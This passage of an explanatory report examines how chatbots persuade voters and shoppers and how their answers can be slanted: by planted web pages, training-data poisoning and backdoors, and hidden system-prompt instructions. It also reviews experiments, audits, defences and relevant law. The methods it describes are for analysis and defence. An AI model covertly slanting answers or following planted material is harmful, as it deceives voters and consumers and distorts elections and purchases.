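The voters most open to persuasion may be the least likely to ask a chatbot. In Caucus AI's poll, 9% of voters who were undecided about Congress expected to use one, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. But a committed Democrat can still be undecided about a school board race. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage (*People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026). A planted page also has the least competition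 in those races.

### Chatbots told to persuade

Most of the large experiments test a chatbot that researchers have instructed to change someone's mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, with 76,977 people in Britain and 19 models, on what makes such a chatbot persuasive. Model size was not the main factor. Fine-tuning could make small, widely available models as persuasive as the largest commercial ones, according to the University of Oxford (2025), so a campaign would not need a leading developer's help.

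The amount of information mattered most. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the most persuasive chatbots supplied the most facts and also the most misinformation. A chatbot that makes more claims has more chances to get one wrong. David Rand, one of the researchers, told the magazine that lies were not more compelling than the truth.

In a December 2025 Nature paper, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. In three countries, a short chat with an AI moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less. Before the 2024 US presidential election, chatbots arguing for the opposing candidate moved Donald Trump's supporters towards Kamala Harris and Harris's supporters towards Trump. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), the effects may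 not carry over to real politics.

The most demanding comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the extra change in agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points.

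| Persuader | Movement towards the persuader's side | Lead of the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

The unrestricted AI therefore moved people by about 13 or 14 points. The debaters included four world champions, and the researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the most persuasive. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply, and the AI averaged 294. When the researchers limited the AI to about 51 words per message and made it wait as long as a human writer would, it did no better than the coached debaters. That fits the 2025 finding that information accounts for most of the persuasive effect.

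Some features of the experiment make large effects more likely. The debaters chose the ten policies for how well they expected to argue them, and the other persuaders used the same list. Participants also rated single policies, and someone who changes their mind about one policy may still vote for the same party.

People do act on these conversations, at least in small ways. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) covered eight causes and found sizable effects among 14,779 British adults. The researchers asked them to sign a real petition with their name and email address or to donate to the organisation behind it. Signing is free and takes a minute, whereas voting for the other party's candidate can mean abandoning a loyalty of many years.

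*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as persuasive as campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. Across three issues, their effects differed by 0.001 percentage points. By contrast, Petrova's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (2025) says that the chatbots in the two December 2025 papers often outperformed television advertising. Differences in the adverts, issues and instructions to the chatbot could all explain the discrepancy. Even by the earlier result, a chatbot that argues for a candidate is about as persuasive as a campaign advert, and campaigns spend a great deal on adverts.

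### Slanted summaries and missing candidates

Outsiders who steer a chatbot rarely get it to argue with users. Lloyd's web page, the Ballot Brief and the sponsored sites about Israel can change a description, a source or a recommendation in an answer that looks like any other, but a web page cannot make the chatbot spend 14 minutes answering objections.

Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR. The chatbot replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could help him compare candidates. On immigration, it listed several positions taken by Senator Shelley Moore Capito. It had found less detailed material from her challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and avoided attributing standard Democratic positions to her without evidence. The answer was careful, but it gave Johnson much more information about one candidate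 than the other. A candidate's campaign or an opponent could fill such a gap by publishing their own web pages.

An answer can also be accurate and still leave out a candidate. In early 2026, States United found no factual errors in the answers it collected from ChatGPT and Google's AI. Yet ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, largely because of a crowded and changing field in Arizona. For secretary of state, a less prominent office, the figure was 28.6%. These omissions didn't require deliberate manipulation. A voter who relies on the list cannot choose a candidate who isn't on it. Experiments in which a chatbot argues for one side of a policy don't measure that kind of influence.

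Experiments with written messages come somewhat closer to testing a slanted answer, since participants read a text instead of debating a machine. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review of such work, reports that messages by GPT-3 raised support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2–4%. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages and interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. If that holds for newer models, one paragraph could have much of the effect of a conversation. The debate experiment gives a reason for doubt, because the AI's effect fell by about 4 points when it had to write less. The written messages also all argued openly for a position, which most chatbot answers about candidates do not.

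Chatbots that only inform people can also affect their choices. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* tested an AI voter guide built on Ballotpedia's data with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Those who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote, and the candidates they chose matched their policy preferences more closely than in the comparison group. They also rated the guide as accurate and unbiased. Macdonald (2026) describes three Canadian-led experiments with nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35, in which a chatbot explained where the parties stood on the issues each person cared about. The researchers found big effects on knowledge.

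The Stanford result is more relevant because it concerns the choice of a candidate. If accurate information brings people's votes closer to their views, inaccurate information from an equally trusted guide could plausibly move them further away. But the match could also have improved because some people adjusted their policy views to fit a candidate they already liked. Trust also doesn't guarantee persuasion, since people can think well of a message without changing their attitudes, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out.

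A chatbot's tendency to agree with users may weaken a slant for some of them and strengthen it for others. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that reinforces what a user already thinks: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." If so, a planted page that praises a Republican would help most with people who had already told the chatbot they leaned Republican. It would gain few new votes, though it might keep a wavering supporter.

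### Spending money on a chatbot's advice

Sellers may not need to be as persuasive as candidates, because a shopper who asks what to buy often has no strong attachment to any brand, and the recommendation alone could decide the purchase. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI persuaded people to buy things. In their own final experiment, they compared AI with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, whom they paid £140 an hour, at raising real money for Save the Children by text. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

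Donating to a well-known charity is still a poor model for choosing between cameras. The donors considered only one cause and knew who would benefit. Someone who asks for the best camera has to choose from several, and may not know that a manufacturer wrote the page the advice was based on.

Labels could help, but only if people notice them and then discount the recommendation, and chatbots' voter guides suggest they may not. Chatbots usually warned Schaul and Duncan that a guide might contain mistakes, or directed them to an official lookup tool, but the warning often came below a long answer that was partly wrong. Jevin West, co-founder of a misinformation centre at the University of Washington, told them that such disclaimers have limited effect because people do not check the official source. This is an expert's judgement about voting information, and shoppers might react more strongly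 to the word "sponsored" than voters do to a general warning.

To test whether labeling paid recommendations changes what people buy and helps them recognize paid promotion, researchers could show people the same recommendation with and without a label, let them spend real money, and then ask which products somebody had paid to promote. The results would matter most where payment affects the recommendation itself, which is not the case with ChatGPT's separately marked advertisements.

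### An illustrative vote count

None of these experiments measured how many votes a slanted answer changes in an election. A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. It is illustrative, and its inputs do not describe any real race. Suppose that 25% of 100,000 voters ask a chatbot about the candidates, 20% of those get an answer slanted towards the same candidate, and the slant wins over 2 in every 100 of them:

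100,000 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 100 votes

If all 100 voters would otherwise have voted for the main opponent, the gap between the two candidates changes by 200 votes. That could decide a very close race but would make no noticeable difference in most races.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two as they were.

| Input | Low value | Votes | High value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
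| Voters who ask about candidates | 9% | 36 | 40% | 160 |
| Askers who get a slanted answer | 1% | 5 | 80% | 400 |
| Readers of a slanted answer who switch | 0.5% | 25 | 13% | 650 |

The values for asking come from the polls, and 40% is a generous upper limit because it includes people who looked up any election information. The 13% for switching is the full effect of an AI that argues its case over several messages, so it is almost certainly too high for a slanted summary. The 2% in the main calculation is at the bottom of the range for messages written by GPT-3, and 0.5% is a guess at the effect when people skim.

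The share of people who get a slanted answer is the least known of the three. It depends on who is steering. One new page about a famous senator might affect almost no answers, while an instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt could affect most of them, since 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and only about half use any chatbot. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers to one kind of question, but a citation doesn't show that an answer was slanted, and reporters, not voters, had written the question. Outsiders cannot see what voters ask or the answers they get. Developers could estimate this share from their own records without publishing anyone's conversations.

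The calculation gives less than one vote with all three inputs at their low values and 4,160 with all three at their high values. A range that wide is of little use for predicting a result, but it shows where better evidence would help. Another poll on chatbot use could change the estimate by a factor of about four, while a good measurement of how often real users get slanted answers could change it by a factor of 80.

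These inputs are probably all higher in obscure races. In a local contest with 10,000 voters, a quarter might ask a chatbot, and one campaign's pages might slant 60% of the answers because there is little other material. If 4% of the voters who get slanted answers switch, the campaign gains 60 votes, or 0.6% of the electorate, compared with 0.1% in the larger race. Paying to steer chatbots might therefore make sense for a county commissioner candidate even if it would waste a Senate candidate's money.

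### Would it work outside an experiment?

Unlike participants in experiments, most voters have not agreed to hold a conversation. They can read one line of an answer and close the window, or ask about the candidates and then vote for their usual party. This makes it very hard to apply the 13-point effect to an election, though less so for voters who go to a chatbot because they want to decide. Johnson spent hours on his ballot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Rand himself, before voting in a school board election, gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked which candidate matched him most closely. Such voters may be more attentive than study participants, but the six in ten adults who read search summaries are probably much less so.

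Many voters also distrust AI. In Caucus AI's poll, 36% thought candidates gave more accurate information about themselves than AI tools did, and 14% thought the reverse. But distrust may not protect people much. Participants in the experiment by Lin and colleagues knew the AI was trying to change their minds, yet it still shifted their views. Users who don't know that a campaign wrote the page an answer draws on have even less reason to be on guard.

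Effects on attitudes can fade. Participants in the debating experiment gave their second rating as soon as the conversation ended, when the arguments were freshest. Someone who reads a slanted answer in September may have forgotten it or heard the other side by November. There is no such delay for a voter who consults a chatbot while filling in a postal ballot. The delay also matters less when the slant is lasting, because people who return to the same chatbot will read the same slant again. Applying the experiments to an election would require knowing how long before voting people ask their questions, and polls on chatbot use provide little information about that.

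Rival campaigns could cancel each other out. Consultants sell the same services to both parties, and the chatbots in the 2024 experiment moved people towards Trump as well as Harris. If both candidates' pages are equally good and reach the same number of voters, the net gain may be close to zero, as it often is with television advertising. The campaigns would then have spent money mostly to avoid falling behind, though voters might learn something if the pages are accurate.

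Competing efforts to slant a chatbot's answers can balance out only if both sides take part. Early adopters have an advantage until their opponents respond, and in a small race the opponent may never notice there is anything to answer. The false accusation against Talarico had no counterpart that could balance it, and a correction takes time to write and publish. A candidate missing from the chatbot's list gains nothing from good web pages that the chatbot does not read. A campaign's web pages also cannot match a slant that the company running the chatbot writes into the system prompt.

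## How well defences work, and what the law requires

Developers can remove planted text before training, search companies can rank a page lower, and chatbots can warn their users. Few of these defences have been tested against political or commercial slant in published research. Developers already filter training text for quality, but Graf and colleagues point out that those filters were not designed to detect hostile insertions.

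### Cleaning the training data

The simplest defence is to leave out known propaganda sites, as the developers of TildeOpen did with the Pravda network. DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl for such material before it reaches the next generation of models. Smaller developers and makers of open models probably need this most, since they rely more on public archives and filter them less. But a list of domains stops working once other sites copy the text, as many ordinary Chinese websites have done with state media. Developers could filter by wording instead, but that would also remove critical articles that quote officials at length.

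To counter planted comments, Graf and colleagues suggest deleting comments or filtering them separately from the article. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag new comments. The researchers tested none of these ideas. Deleting every comment would stop this kind of attack but also remove useful discussion. Comparing crawls would catch a wave of posts on old pages, but it would also flag ordinary conversations and miss comments planted before the first crawl. WordPress appears on 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings in WordPress could make automated posting harder across much of the web.

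Graf and colleagues tested rewriting by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. Only 6.7% of the trigger phrases for a harmful-request backdoor survived, compared with about two-thirds of the claims that one brand is better than another. A faithful paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning, including its slant. Rewriting may still help more against brand claims than their survival rate suggests, because about half of the surviving claims lost their question-and-answer format, and planted text without that format had almost no effect on the largest models after fine-tuning.

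Post-training may be the strongest of these defences, though nobody designed it as one. It removed most of the brand preference from Graf and colleagues' largest models. But planted preferences survived it in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so developers would need to measure any preference that remains.

### Choosing what a chatbot reads

A company can block a site from its chatbot's searches as soon as it learns of a problem. OpenAI cut ChatGPT's citations of the Ballot Brief within weeks of hearing from The Washington Post. However, a blocked site's claims can still reach the chatbot, as GDI found when it excluded a list of sites from Claude's searches.

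A search system can also rank pages by how reliable their sources are. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this and found some improvement, but worse results than ordinary ranking for some questions. The test was too small to establish statistical significance, and it did not cover attackers who fake a reliable source's label. The paper concludes that a system also needs to judge the content.

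Models are not yet good at judging the credibility of text. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three open models rated genuine and machine-generated passages for credibility on a seven-point scale. The genuine passages scored only 0.38 to 0.62 points higher. This suggests that models give fluent invented text nearly as much credit as real reporting, but it doesn't measure how often they believe falsehoods, because not all the generated passages were false.

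Credible sources do not guarantee accurate answers either. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), Perplexity cited the most credible sources of the chatbots tested, with only 0.7% not credible. Yet in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, 14 of Perplexity's 30 answers repeated a false claim. The two tests used different questions, and NewsGuard's was small.

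For data voids, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* proposes that search engines show a warning when a query turns up little reliable material, and pass the warning on to chatbots. Some search engines already show such warnings, though inconsistently. The paper also suggests that search engines work with news organisations to fill gaps in advance. A warning might have helped with the false accusation against Talarico, because a chatbot could have replied that the claim was hours old and no established outlet had confirmed it. Nobody seems to have tested whether users would heed such a warning.

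Some companies rely on trusted sources for election information. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI directed ChatGPT users who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. Such sources suit questions about dates and polling places, which have official answers. They don't help a voter who asks which candidate would be better for small businesses, because election officials don't compare candidates' policies.

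### The power to rank sources

Any company that decides which sources a chatbot trusts also influences which opinions its users encounter. An outlet can get a low rating because it is new, small or unpopular with the raters, and it may never learn why chatbots stopped citing it. This control can also introduce a slant, as when xAI told Grok to assume that some media reports are biased.

The main argument for having companies judge sources is that a chatbot has to choose among them anyway. It reads a handful of pages out of thousands, and if the company doesn't judge them, the choice is left to whoever publishes most or matches the question best. That would favour the Pravda network over a local newspaper with a paywall.

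Google's experience in Europe illustrates the conflict. Its site reputation policy targets content that an outsider places on a trusted site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. The placements Visigent proposed for Mike Minogue could fall under this policy, although Google exempts advertorials meant for a publication's own readers. Google's staff judge whether a page really belongs to the host site from evidence such as the page's design, quality and stated author.

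After discussions with the European Commission, Google stopped applying these penalties to search results in the European Economic Area on August 30, 2026. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) states that it may instead rank the affected section separately from the rest of the site. Google warns that applying EU competition rules too broadly could prevent it from dealing with real threats to its results, though it has an obvious interest in keeping its discretion. Separate ranking may be the better remedy anyway, because buyers of paid placements want the host site's reputation, and separate ranking could deny them that without hiding the page.

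Rules about conduct are easier to defend than ratings of outlets, because they can apply equally to both sides. Google's spam policies prohibit hidden text and groups of sites created to disguise mass production, whatever opinions the pages express. Site owners can ask Google to review a penalty. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that the May update added no new rules and only clarified that the existing ones cover AI answers. Even neutral rules give Google power, because it decides when to enforce them.

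### What users can do

Citations let a user see who published a claim, but in tests by Nestaas and colleagues, Copilot usually didn't mention the page that had manipulated it. Labels help only if the chatbot repeats them, and Perplexity and Copilot didn't repeat them for the Israeli-funded Paxpoint.

A user can ask who owns the cited site, who paid for it and whether any independent source agrees. These questions should work best when the sponsor has left a public record. If few sources cover the subject, further searching may lead back to the planted pages. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* recommends teaching people how to verify answers as well as warning them about chatbots, because distrust alone can send them to worse sources.

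### Does a trained-in slant require full retraining?

A company can quickly stop a chatbot from reading a page, but deleting planted text from the training data doesn't reverse the changes that text already made to the model's parameters. DFRLab concludes that the only fix is a full and very expensive retraining.

Full retraining does not always work, because the developer has to find the planted text first. *Potion* (2024) tested this with small image-recognition models. The researchers planted a backdoor in 0.2% to 2% of the training images, then gave each repair method a list of some or all of the planted images. Retraining from scratch without the listed images removed only 40.68% of the poison, because the new model learned the same trigger from the planted images that remained. The researchers' own method, which altered the existing model, removed 93.72%. These percentages won't transfer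 to political slant in a chatbot, which is a much broader target than a backdoor in an image classifier, but chatbot developers will still face the problem of undiscovered poison.

Developers can also reduce a known slant in a trained model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how outside groups changed DeepSeek-R1 without retraining it from scratch. Some fine-tuned it on factual answers to questions it had refused, and others removed the parameters most associated with censorship. The altered models refused fewer political questions and kept most of their other abilities.

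Stopping refusals does not necessarily remove the slant, as Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, found. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested two open models alongside versions that other people had edited to stop them refusing requests. The models judged pairs of opposing statements, mostly about Taiwan's status, and Ko scored them as follows:

score = P("yes" to Taiwan's position) − P("yes" to Beijing's position)

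The score runs from −1 to +1. The edited version of Qwen, a Chinese model, no longer refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and its scores rose by between 0.21 and 0.34. It still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. A four-sentence system prompt then raised its score to between +0.93 and +0.97 in English and both Chinese scripts.

Adding the prompt took little effort and overrode the slant but did not remove it, so anyone who ran the model without the prompt would get the old answers. The prompt also pushed the model almost all the way to Taiwan's side, which only someone who accepts that side's answers would consider a correction. Overriding a slant also requires knowing about it, so neither a prompt nor targeted fine-tuning can address a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

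### Finding a slant that the developer added

Outside audits can miss a slant that appears only in some languages or scripts. Ko asked Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The probability of "yes" was 91% in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, 6% for the same sentence in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and 3% in English. NVIDIA had disclosed that it tested for bias only in English, and an outside auditor who did the same would have found nothing wrong.

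The Bolt case also shows the limits of disclosing training data. NVIDIA's documentation lists post-training data generated with Chinese developers' models, but it doesn't reveal whether that data affected the answers about Taiwan. The cause could equally be ordinary web text. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in text about Taiwan written in Simplified characters as in text written in Traditional characters. There is no evidence that NVIDIA intended the slant.

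The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary may reveal heavy reliance on one government's media, but probably not a set as small as the 52 examples that Yan and colleagues used to slant Alpaca's answers about Joe Biden.

Published system prompts are easier to check. If a developer offers the same model without its usual prompt, researchers can add the published prompt and compare the answers with those of the public chatbot. A consistent difference would suggest that the developer uses instructions it has not published, although different search results or settings could also explain it. This comparison cannot detect a slant introduced in training, because both versions would share it.

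### An undisclosed partisan site

Somebody could build a voter guide like the Ballot Brief, write more favourable profiles for one party's candidates and hide who owns it. Whether this is legal depends mostly on who the owner is and who pays.

US federal campaign-finance law requires disclaimers on political committees' own websites and on many political adverts that someone pays to place on other people's sites. A private citizen who publishes a partisan guide on a personal site generally needs no disclaimer, even if many chatbots cite it. The federal rules cover only federal elections, so state law would apply to placements for a candidate for governor, such as Minogue.

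According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) covers people who engage in political activities in the United States for a foreign principal, which can be a government, party, company or individual. They must register within ten days of agreeing to do the work and label their material. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The label must state conspicuously that the agent is distributing the material for the foreign principal, according to the statute as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

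The public knows about Clock Tower X because of FARA, but the law requires the agent to label its material, not a chatbot that later repeats it. FARA also offers little protection against the Pravda network, whose operators work abroad and have no reason to register.

The labelling rules may soon change. In January 2025 the Justice Department proposed to define "informational materials" for the first time and set more specific labelling requirements, according to FARA.us' *DOJ Finally Publishes Proposed Revisions to FARA Regulations*. In August 2026 it indicated that it was considering a final rule with many of its proposals, including clearer requirements for digital media. The department gave no publication date, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026).

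Enforcement has been light. In February 2025 the attorney general limited criminal FARA charges to cases resembling traditional espionage, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*. A hidden website that praises a foreign government would not obviously qualify. In September 2026 the Justice Department reminded the public that undisclosed agents can face criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Wiley, in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, reads the reminder as a possible sign of more enforcement.

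The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, covers more domestic conduct. It requires a label naming the sponsor on messages that a political actor pays for or produces as part of a campaign, and on other paid messages designed to influence a vote. A party that secretly ran the voter guide would probably have to label it, but a citizen who wrote it unpaid, as a personal opinion, would not.

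### A paid product ranking

Consumer law is stricter about hidden payment. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. In 2020 it settled a case against LendEDU, a website that called its rankings of financial products objective while selling places in them. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews and company-run review sites that pose as independent.

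A company that ranks its own product first on a signed blog faces less legal risk if its claims are true. An American seller that copied the Apollo-9 campaign, with its reviews by fictional customers, would break the rule on fake reviews. The law is less clear if every page carries a proper disclosure but the chatbot leaves it out, because the seller has been honest and nobody has paid the chatbot's developer to promote the product. FARA would rarely apply to a foreign seller, because it exempts private, nonpolitical commercial activity.

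EU consumer law requires companies to disclose when someone has paid for a higher ranking in search results. If a chatbot's recommendations count as search results, its developer could not secretly sell first place. This rule applies less clearly when a seller pays an outside website and the chatbot merely finds that website's page.

### A developer's secret slant

No general US law requires a chatbot to be politically neutral, and the constitutional protection of free speech would make such a law difficult to write. If a company advertised its chatbot as unbiased and secretly trained it to favour a party, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its customers. The FTC would find it much harder to pursue a company that made no such promise. The US order on "woke AI" applies only to models that federal agencies buy.

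The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A secret instruction to praise one party might count as deceptive, but a regulator would also have to show its effect on voters' decisions. No published study has measured that effect for a slanted answer in a real election.

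The Digital Services Act (DSA) does not depend on such proof. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT would face the DSA's stricter rules for very large search engines (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to assess and reduce risks, including those to electoral processes. Fines can reach 6% of global annual turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. The law does not ban political slant, but OpenAI would have to treat a slant that threatened an election as a risk to reduce.

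The designation also gives outsiders new ways to look for a slant. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that vetted researchers can request internal data to study these risks, and that OpenAI must submit to independent audits and publish a repository of its adverts. Researchers could use the internal data to find out how often real users receive slanted answers.

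It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If regulators or courts reject that reading, a slant that OpenAI trained into the model might go unreviewed in answers ChatGPT gives without searching.
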